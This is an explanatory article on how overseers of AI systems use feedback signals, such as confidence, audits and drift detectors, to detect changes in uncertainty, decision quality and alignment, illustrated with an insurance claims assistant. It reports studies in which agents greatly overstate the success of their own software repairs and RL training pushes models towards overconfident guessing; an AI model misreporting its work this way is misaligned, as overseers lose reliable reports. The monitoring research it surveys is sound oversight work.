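# Feedback signals for human oversight of AI: detecting changes in uncertainty, decision quality and value alignment

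## What a feedback signal is and how overseers use it

In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a feedback signal is recorded information that someone responsible for a system can use to learn about its present state. Examples include confidence scores, audit results, complaint counts and a language model's written reasoning. The idea predates AI and comes from control engineering and cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organisations, which Norbert Wiener set out in 1948. People who oversee AI depend on these signals because they rarely watch a system work directly.

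Suppose an insurance company uses an AI assistant to sort 10,000 claims a day into "pay", "refuse" and "refer to a person", and the assistant gets 2% of them wrong. Nobody in the company knows which 200 decisions are wrong each day. Staff instead have the confidence that the assistant attaches to each decision, a daily audit in which an experienced claims handler re-examines 500 random cases, customer complaints, and the number of claims in each category.

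### The control loop

The staff and the assistant form what engineers call a control loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat for as long as there is a goal to pursue. Its running example is an office thermostat meant to keep a building within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares the reading with that goal and turns the heating on or off, and the next measurement reflects the effect.

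A fuller version, with room in it for human beings, comes from Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in complex systems. Applied to the insurer, the loop runs like this:

1. The controlled process is whatever someone wants to keep within bounds: the assistant, together with the stream of claims it works on.
2. A sensor turns some aspect of that process into a signal. The daily audit is a sensor, even though it consists of a person with a checklist.
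3. The controller, in this case the manager of the claims department, uses the signal to update a process model, meaning her current beliefs about what the process is doing.
4. She compares that picture with a reference, the value or range that the signal should have. Hers might be an audited error rate of about 2%, and never above 3%.
5. If the two disagree, she acts. She can send all claims of one type to people, ask the developers for a correction or switch the assistant off. The next audit shows what the action did.

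Leveson and Thomas treat the comparison with a reference as part of the controller's decision rules. In management theory, as Chin and colleagues describe it, a separate component called an "assessor" makes the comparison, between measurement and action.

The process model deserves the most attention because people act on what they believe about a system, whatever its actual state. A driver with working brakes and good eyesight can still back into a wall if she believes the car is in Park when it is in Reverse. The lecture slides *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) list what such a model contains: the current state, the ways the process can change state, and the relations that should hold among its variables. The claims manager might believe that about 2% of today's decisions are wrong, that errors rise when policy wording changes, and that refusals and complaints normally rise together. Chin and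 colleagues conclude from the "good regulator theorem" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment it is trying to influence.

Overseers' mental models of a system also become outdated. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's approach to AI and repeats her observation that control often weakens without anyone noticing. When nothing has gone wrong for a while, people grow complacent, and their mental models no longer match the system, which has since changed.

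Missing feedback can also cause damage. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, while the pedals in the real aircraft did not. The real aircraft pitches down slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out this movement. Without that cue, pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than they needed to.

The handbook derives the signals a controller needs from the controller's responsibilities. An aircraft's brake control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect one. The same reasoning applies to the claims manager. If her job includes stopping wrongful refusals, she has to know how many refusals are wrong. She needs an audit of refused claims to find out, because the assistant's speed and average confidence don't measure this.

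### Deviations, and changes in the signal alone

A deviation is a departure of the system from its reference. The signal can change even when the system has not deviated. For example, if the true error rate is 2%, an audit of 500 randomly chosen claims a day will find ten errors on average, but the count will vary between about four and sixteen on most days, depending on which claims are chosen. A day with fifteen errors may therefore be due to chance alone.

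Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, an argument for using formal control theory on AI, offers a toy model that makes the difference easy to see:

y = c·w + v

Here y is a measured score for performance or safety, w is the state of the system (in Perrier's version, the model's internal parameters), c is a fixed set of weights that determines how the state affects the score, and v is random noise. The supervisor tries to keep y close to a target set by policy, such as a toxicity score below some limit.

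A deviation is a movement of w away from where it should be, while a change in v alone is noise. Perrier treats c as known and fixed, but in an office it changes often, such as when a stricter auditor takes over, someone revises the checklist, or a software update rescales the confidence scores. The signal then jumps even though the assistant hasn't changed. The system can also deviate a long way without changing the score, because when w has many dimensions and y is a single number, any change in w at right angles to c leaves y the same.

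For the equation to fit the insurer, the state w has to include the mix of incoming claims as well as the model. An assistant's parameters normally stay fixed between updates, and many of its problems come from the claims people send it.

A monitor is a tool or procedure that turns signals into a score, a report or an alarm. It might be a dashboard, a weekly memo, or a script that emails the manager when the seven-day error rate passes 3%. A monitor cannot recover information that no sensor picked up.

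### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that academic and policy writing often conflates oversight with control. They propose that control is operational and happens before or during use, while oversight is a matter of policy and governance or happens afterwards. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight often detects them, corrects them or creates incentives to avoid future ones.

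At the insurer, a hard rule that the assistant may never refuse a claim above $20,000 is control. The audit of yesterday's decisions is oversight, and so is a customer's right to appeal. An alarm that alerts someone to odd patterns is what Manheim and Homewood call passive oversight, since nobody watches continuously. They insist that preventive oversight always needs control, so the alarm prevents harm only if the person who responds to it has some means of control.

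The line between oversight and control is not sharp. Their example is an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. This can be described as a machine with a separate overseer or as one larger system that includes the inspector, and they let management choose, provided it records the choice. The clerk who handles the claims referred by the assistant is in the same position as the inspector. They also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and steps in, but this is hard to reconcile with a definition that classes real-time operational action as control.

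*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly. In its working definition, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, oversight is a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

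In that definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign and train particular people, usually at several levels. To monitor is to observe behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. To intervene can mean anything from correcting one output to retraining the whole system, and it requires an overseer who can recognise when action is necessary and has the power to take it.

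Gaube and colleagues count stopping a wrong payment while it is under way as oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood call it control. The broader usage suits the study of feedback signals better, because the same signal often serves both control and oversight in the narrower sense. The distinction is still a reason to check whether each signal arrives early enough to prevent an error. The assistant's confidence is available before the money leaves the account, while an appeal arrives weeks after a refusal, when the overseer can only repair the damage.

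### Four things to watch

An overseer has to track four things. Internal uncertainty is how uncertain the AI system is, or should be, about its output. External uncertainty comes from the conditions of use, such as changing inputs, users, rules and outcomes. Decision quality is how good a decision was, given the information available and the consequences of each kind of error. Value alignment is how well the system's behavior fits the values of the people it should serve.

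Conditions of use, decision quality and signals of internal uncertainty can change separately. Suppose the assistant has so far reported an average confidence of 98% and been right 98% of the time. Then a river floods a town, and the next day 1,500 of the 10,000 claims are for flood damage, which the assistant has rarely handled. It gets 20% of those wrong, which is 300 errors. At its usual 2% error rate, it makes another 170 errors on the other 8,500 claims. The total is 470, more than double the usual 200. But the flood claims mention wet floors and ruined kitchens, much as claims for burst pipes do, so the assistant treats them as familiar. Its average confidence, the only signal of internal uncertainty in this example, stays at 98%.

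Value alignment can change even when the other signals don't. If the usual 200 errors began to affect mostly customers who write in a second language, the company would be treating those customers unfairly, but the error rate would still be 2% and the confidence still 98%.

Barrett and colleagues describe a loss scenario similar to the flood case: conditions shift, the AI generalises poorly, monitoring misses the shift, and the controller still believes that the old conditions hold. They derived this scenario by reasoning through the parts of the loop, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often real systems stay confident in such circumstances.

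### Requisite variety

A manager who watched only average confidence would have missed the flood. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, stated a general limit on what anyone in her position can do. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to counter. The reasoning is short. If a controller meets two different disturbances with the same response, two different outcomes follow, and at least one of them is not the outcome the controller wanted. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn write the law as

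V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V stands for variety, E for the outcomes that matter, D for the disturbances and R for the controller's responses. K is buffering, meaning whatever absorbs disturbances without anyone having to respond. On a logarithmic scale, in bits, eight equally likely kinds of disturbance (a flood, a new fraud scheme, a change in policy wording and so on) have a variety of 3. A manager with only two responses has a variety of 1. Without buffering, at least 2 bits of variety remain in the outcomes, which is four different results where she wanted one.

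Having more responses does not help someone who cannot tell which one to use. A dictionary entry, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, gives this as a second reading of the law, on which the available information limits how much appropriate selection a controller can make. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* puts it into the formula with an extra term:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

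H is again variety, now measured as uncertainty, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty about which response to choose for a given disturbance. Suppose the manager has eight responses, one for each kind of trouble, but her single warning light shows only which half of the list the trouble is in. She picks at random among the four responses that might fit. Then H(D) and H(R) are both 3 bits and H(R|D) is 2 bits, so the outcomes keep at least 2 bits of variety, the same minimum as when she had only two responses.

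An overseer who sees only one number can learn little from it about the cause of a disturbance, even though the number can take many values. A flood, a fraud scheme or a stricter auditor could each lower audited accuracy from 98% to 95.3%, but they call for quite different actions. Some disturbances, such as errors drifting towards one group of customers, do not change the number.

An overseer doesn't need a separate signal for everything that could happen. Heylighen and Joslyn reject the popular version of the law, which leaves out K, the buffering term. Their counterexample on Principia Cybernetica Web is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet copes with a complicated environment. The insurer could add buffering by waiting two weeks before any refusal takes effect. Switching the assistant off also works against both a flood and a fraud scheme, contrary to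 the assumption that one response to two disturbances leaves two outcomes, though it leaves people to handle 10,000 claims a day. Nobody can list every disturbance a real system might face, so the law is more useful for testing whether a design's signals separate disturbances that call for different actions than as something to calculate. Unlike average confidence, a count of claims by cause and postcode would distinguish the flood from the stricter auditor.

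Overseers must also be able to use the actions available to them in practice. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice, and give the example of a heating system that someone has configured never to run at full power. A claims manager who is allowed to switch the assistant off, but would miss her targets every time she did, has much less effective variety than her job description suggests. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

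## Internal uncertainty: what a system's confidence shows

The confidence figure on each decision is the claims manager's only signal of internal uncertainty, meaning the assistant's own uncertainty. She would like to rely on the figure because it costs far less than the daily audit, but she can do so only to the extent that more confident decisions are more often correct.

A system can be right at 60% confidence and wrong at 99%, so uncertainty is not the same as error. Calibration describes many decisions at once. A calibrated system gets 90% of its 90%-confidence decisions right, 80% of its 80%-confidence decisions, and so on. A perfectly calibrated assistant that decides 10,000 claims a day with an average confidence of 98% still gets about 200 wrong. Hedged wording, such as "this probably falls under the exclusion", is a matter of style, and a developer can switch it on or off with a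 line of instructions without changing any decision. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimation, which produces an uncertainty signal, from calibration, which corrects its size against real outcomes, and communication, which puts it in a form that a person can read.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguity

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The assistant may be unsure about a claim because it has never read the policy's clause on garden sheds, and reading the clause would resolve the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself. If the customer's only photo shows a damp wall that either rain or a burst pipe could have caused, no amount of training on insurance policies will show which one did. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*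 that the distinction matters because it points to different actions. An ambiguous case calls for a question to the customer, whereas a gap in knowledge calls for looking something up or passing the case to a person.

There is a standard formula for the split. Imagine a set of models, each a plausible product of the same training data. Then

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + I

H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for an even choice between two. I is mutual information, which here measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models both give a claim a 50% chance of being payable. Each has an entropy of 0.69, and because they agree, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose one model is certain the claim is payable and the other is certain it isn't. Their average prediction is still 50%,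 which has an entropy of 0.69, but each model's own entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

The insurer has only one model, so there is no disagreement to measure and I is zero by construction. The formula then assigns all the uncertainty to ambiguity, even when the real cause is ignorance. Lin and colleagues list the substitutes researchers use for multiple models, such as a set of copies fine-tuned with little compute.

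Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, think there is a more fundamental problem, which is that definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty conflict. When two models are each certain of opposite answers, as in the earlier example, the formula gives the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but a rival definition that counts how many models remain plausible puts it close to zero, because training has ruled out all but two. The meaning of "irreducible" is also unclear. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, a better model will reduce the leftover error but more data will not, and theorists disagree about whether that error counts as irreducible. Estimates of the two quantities are also nearly interchangeable in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests on image classifiers in which the rank correlation between them ran from 0.8 to 0.999. The distinction is even less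 clear for a system that can ask questions, since uncertainty about the damp wall stops being irreducible once the assistant asks for a second photo.

They would keep the terms, which they still find useful in training and in choosing what data to collect, but they ask people who use them to state which definition they mean. For the manager, the practical test is probably whether a question or a look-up reduces the uncertainty.

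### Ways to compute a confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Four tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.66, and twenty come to 0.12, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one even when each token is equally probable. Averaging over length reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Another measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations are plausible. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that in reasoning text, high entropy may reflect useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy may reflect a sound conclusion or an early commitment to a wrong one.

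Token measures also mix up doubt about the answer with doubt about the phrasing. "Pay the claim" and "approve payment" split the probability between them even though they mean the same thing. One solution is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the answers agree. With three possible categories, this only requires counting the matching answers. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

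Suppose someone asks the assistant ten times why it refused a claim. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Six answers say that the policy excludes slow leaks, three that the customer missed the deadline, and one that the claim is a duplicate. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the version for models that do not reveal their token probabilities, in which each group's share of the answers stands in for its probability:

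SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. For ten answers, the score ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning. The result shows only that the assistant's reasons vary a good deal from one attempt to the next, not how likely the assistant is to be wrong.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) made the method widely known. The study aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with the random seed. It tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and LLaMA 2-era models, with ten samples per question. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one,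 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The grouping sometimes failed, for instance by treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues also stated that their method does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

The simplest signal is stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked how confident it is. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities. A variant, P(True), shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to the word "True". In the 2024 tests, P(True) scored 0.698.

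A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, using past answers with known results, to predict whether a new answer is correct. Probes take little compute to run. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the extra compute of sampling for semantic entropy at five to ten times that of a single answer. Probes trained to approximate semantic entropy from one pass avoid this extra sampling. However, probes need labelled examples that resemble future cases. A probe of this general type scored 0.687 on average in the 2024 tests and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

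### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Any of these signals that takes the form of a probability can be scored once someone knows which decisions were right. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of decisions that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin. A lower ECE is better.

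Suppose the insurer checks all 10,000 decisions on an ordinary day and again on the day of the flood. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the assistant uses only two confidence values. It treats flood claims as familiar, so they get the same mix of values as other claims.

| Day | Confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 9,000 | 8,910 | 0.990 | 0 |
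| Ordinary | 0.89 | 1,000 | 890 | 0.890 | 0 |
| Flood | 0.99 | 9,000 | 8,653 | 0.961 | 0.029 |
| Flood | 0.89 | 1,000 | 877 | 0.877 | 0.013 |

The ECE is 0 on the ordinary day and about 0.027 on the flood day (0.9 × 0.029 + 0.1 × 0.013). The Brier score rises from 0.0187 to 0.0449, mostly because each error at 0.99 confidence adds 0.98 to the sum of squared errors.

A signal with a perfect ECE can still be useless. If the assistant attached 0.98 to every claim, its ECE on the ordinary day would also be 0, but the manager could not tell which claims to send to a person. The Brier score is only slightly worse for the constant figure than for the two-value signal (0.0196 against 0.0187), while the difference in AUROC is clearer (0.5 against 0.73). Lin and colleagues recommend reporting all three types of measure because they can rank the same signals differently.

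ECE also depends on the number of decisions checked and on where the bins begin and end. The insurer's real audit covers 500 claims, of which only about 50 would be in the 0.89 group. With so few cases, a perfectly calibrated assistant would typically show an ECE of around 0.007 from chance alone.

### What a shift in confidence can show

Without an audit, the manager sees only the table's first two columns of numbers, confidence and decisions. These are identical on both days, although errors rose from 200 to 470.

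If the system stayed calibrated, its average confidence would predict its accuracy, and a fall from 98% to 96% would mean 400 errors in 10,000 claims instead of 200. But the events that worry an overseer, such as unfamiliar claims or a new version of the model, are also the most likely to break calibration. A fall in confidence is therefore a good reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't reliably show how many more errors there are. The cause could be harder or vaguer claims, a new instruction to the assistant, or a software update that rescales the figure. Breaking confidence down by type of claim helps, since the overall average can hide a sharp drop among roof claims. Stable confidence is weaker evidence of stable accuracy than it looks, because a system can stay confident when it is wrong.

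Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For every wrong answer to a set of trivia and science questions, they drew 15 more samples and labelled the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested how well different signals separated wrong answers from right ones in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to guessing or worse.

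The semantic entropy result follows largely from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree, so its entropy is about zero, while right answers sometimes vary. The other signals also got worse, which is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it. Scores for probes that Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Across nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that resampling cannot catch.

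A second model can catch some self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a different model's activations, the range on self-consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93. *CoE* (2026) bases an uncertainty measure on the same observation, that several models can each have low entropy and still give different answers. The insurer could run a second, unrelated model on a sample of claims and track how often the two disagree. This would help with the flood only if the second model handled flood claims better.

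### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for each correct final answer. It gets no reward for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance, so it always has an incentive to guess, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes.

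Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with others to the same problem. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model became more accurate but also more overconfident. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which depends only on correctness and so never penalises a model for putting all its probability on one answer. They present this collapse as the only optimum, which overstates it, since a model that divides its probability among several correct answers earns the same reward.

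One remedy is to include the Brier score in the reward as a penalty. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21, and if it states 1.0, the expected penalty is 0.30. Stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward of this type and reported better calibration and accuracy. In tests by Ma and colleagues, however, the method lowered calibration error but left the model less accurate than plain GRPO. Their own method gives separate rewards to the reasoning and to the confidence figure that follows it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it cut the original model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy.

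Developers can also raise or lower a model's confidence through training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some reward schemes that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence, and finds that models tend to pick up the matching bias. If the assistant's average confidence jumps on the day its supplier installs a new version, the training alone may explain the jump.

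### Agents over many steps

An agent is a system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code and reading the results. Its overseer needs to know the probability that the whole task will succeed, and there is no simple way to calculate this from the agent's confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two steps each succeed half the time and the agent reports 50% confidence in each, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true figure is 50% if the steps always succeed together and 0% if they never do.

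Asking the agent about the whole task avoids the multiplication, but the answers have been far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Another copy of the same model then inspected each repair, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its repairs worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

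Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by the same amount on good and bad repairs, so the instruction didn't help distinguish them. An ordinary statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, also without making them better at identifying failures. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on bad repairs, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

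The same experiment shows a limit to what a second model can offer. When the three models predicted success or failure before any work began, they all made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Models that make different factual errors can still overestimate their success on the same tasks.

Confidence also drifts during a task, and whether it rises or falls depends on the model and on how the question is asked. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every action on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues prompted a separate reviewer to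 look for signs of confusion, and found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The estimate fell almost equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop gave little warning of failure.

Lin and colleagues measured the gap between a model's stated chance of success and its actual success rate at each step. On 300 questions that required several searches, Qwen2.5-32B underestimated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 at the sixth. Pooling all the steps gave a moderate calibration error of 0.125, which hid both the early underestimate and the later overestimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, 72% against 66%, but was overconfident at every step, and its pooled error was twice as large.

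The agents were also overconfident late in longer runs. In a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 too high over the last ten, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 30 too high to 83 too high. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most of those still going at step 45 are failing, and the agents did not lower their estimates to match. A forecast based only on the step number beat both agents' stated confidence on calibration, Brier score and AUROC. Llama's AUROC was 0.29, so its confidence was usually higher in failing runs than in successful ones. On the search questions, however, Gemini's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did. These results cover particular models and tasks, so the insurer would have to run the comparison on its own claims.

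Training against final outcomes can improve the forecast. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence at each step matched the eventual result of the run. In the same simulated household, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in task success. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and someone deciding whether to interrupt a run needs that information.

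In separate experiments on recorded runs, low token entropy (a sign that the agent is certain of its wording) at first predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. As a side effect, the training cut average entropy to about a sixth of its former level, and in two of the three test environments low entropy now predicted failure, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. A monitor that passed low-entropy runs without review would have favoured failed runs in those two environments, so an overseer who relies on such a signal has to check it against audited outcomes each time the model changes.

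## External uncertainty: detecting change in the conditions of use

The flood created external uncertainty, which comes from the conditions of use, but the assistant's average confidence did not reveal it. The claims manager needs other signals to detect such changes, and which ones will work depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

In what follows, x is an input (the full contents of a claim) and y is the right answer (the decision an expert would make under the current rules). P(x) is the distribution of claims, P(y) is the distribution of right answers, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given claim.

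In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x)

The flood is a covariate shift. Far more claims describe flooded houses, but the policy covers each of them exactly as before.

In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, while claims with the same right answer look as they always did:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y)

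Suppose fraudulent claims rise from 2% to 6% of an insurer's total in a recession but look just like those of earlier years. Suppose also that half of all fraudulent claims, but only 5% of honest ones, come from new customers who send no photos. The chance that a claim from such a customer is fraudulent then rises from 17% to 39%. An assistant that learned from claims made before the recession will pay too many of these claims.

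In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes:

P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x), while P_new(x) = P_old(x)

The policy excludes damage from slow leaks, but suppose a new law obliges insurers to pay for it from 1 January. The insurer was right to refuse such a claim in December but has to pay an identical one in January.

Hospitals face the same problems. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives two examples: new laboratory instruments can change the inputs, and updated treatment guidelines can change how inputs relate to outcomes. The two kinds of change probably seldom occur alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how many patients have a disease, while mutations can change its symptoms, and that nobody can verify the assumption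 that only one of the two has changed.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The simplest detector sorts claims into categories and compares their shares with those of a reference period. Lenders do this with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Here p is a category's share now and q is its share in the reference period. Suppose the insurer files flood and storm claims under one code, which normally covers 5% of claims, almost all for storm damage. On the day after the flood the code covers 15%, almost all for flood damage. With every other claim in a second category,

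PSI = (0.15 − 0.05) ln(0.15/0.05) + (0.85 − 0.95) ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.110 + 0.011 ≈ 0.12

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The flood counts as a minor change under either rule, although it more than doubled the assistant's errors.

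Fixed limits also don't account for the number of claims and categories, both of which affect how large the index gets by chance. With 21 codes and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.002 for 10,000 claims, but about 0.1 for a branch that handles 200. The index also fails when a category is empty. If flood claims had their own code and the reference month contained none, q would be zero and the PSI infinite.

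The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on a single number, such as the amount claimed, without grouping the values into categories. For each possible amount, it compares the share of old claims that fall below it with the share of new claims that do. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The insurer mixes last month's claims with today's, trains a small model to guess which period each claim comes from, and tests it on claims left out of training. If the two periods don't differ, the classifier's AUROC will be about 0.5. A classifier that used only the flood-and-storm code would reach 0.55 on the day after the flood. With 10,000 claims from each period, chance rarely moves the AUROC by more than 0.01, so even this small rise is clear evidence of a shift. The manager can then read the claims that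 the classifier most confidently assigns to today and see that they mention a river.

Text can also be compared by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of embeddings are. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) sets out the formula, which in words is

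MMD² = average similarity among old texts + average similarity among new texts − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Similarity ranges from nearly 0 for distant embeddings to 1 for identical ones. In a simplified case, claims of the same type have a similarity of 1, and flood claims have a similarity of 0 to all other claims. If flood claims rise from 5% to 15%, MMD² is 0.905 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.815 = 0.02. But flood claims read much like claims for burst pipes. If flood claims had a similarity of 0.9 to all other claims, MMD² would be only 0.002, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

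These methods compare groups of inputs, so they can detect changes that no single input reveals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses MMD to detect people who send a model many questions in order to copy it. Each question looks ordinary, so the detector compares a window of incoming questions with a reference window. Similarly, 1,500 flood claims in a day are unusual even if each claim looks ordinary.

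### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

None of these detectors uses labels (known right answers), so none can detect the new law on slow leaks if customers keep describing leaks as they did before.

The proof is short. Take any rule A that looks at n claims and gives 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. The rule may also use the assistant's decisions and confidence, since an unchanged assistant derives both from the claims. The probability of an alarm is

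Pr(alarm) = Σ A(x₁, …, xₙ) P(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible batches of claims. The right answers, y, appear nowhere in this expression. If the law leaves the distribution of claims as it was, the probability of an alarm is the same before and after 1 January. A detector that gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days will also give an alarm on 5% of the days after the change, which is no better than guessing. Suppose the assistant correctly refused 300 slow-leak claims a day in December. If it goes on refusing them, its errors rise from 200 to 500 a day without any effect on the claims, the decisions or the confidence.

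Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a more general version and credits the basic point to earlier work on data streams. In one test of this, a score that pooled a model's predicted errors over 10,000 images detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. In simulated stock trading, a monitor that used partial outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.796.

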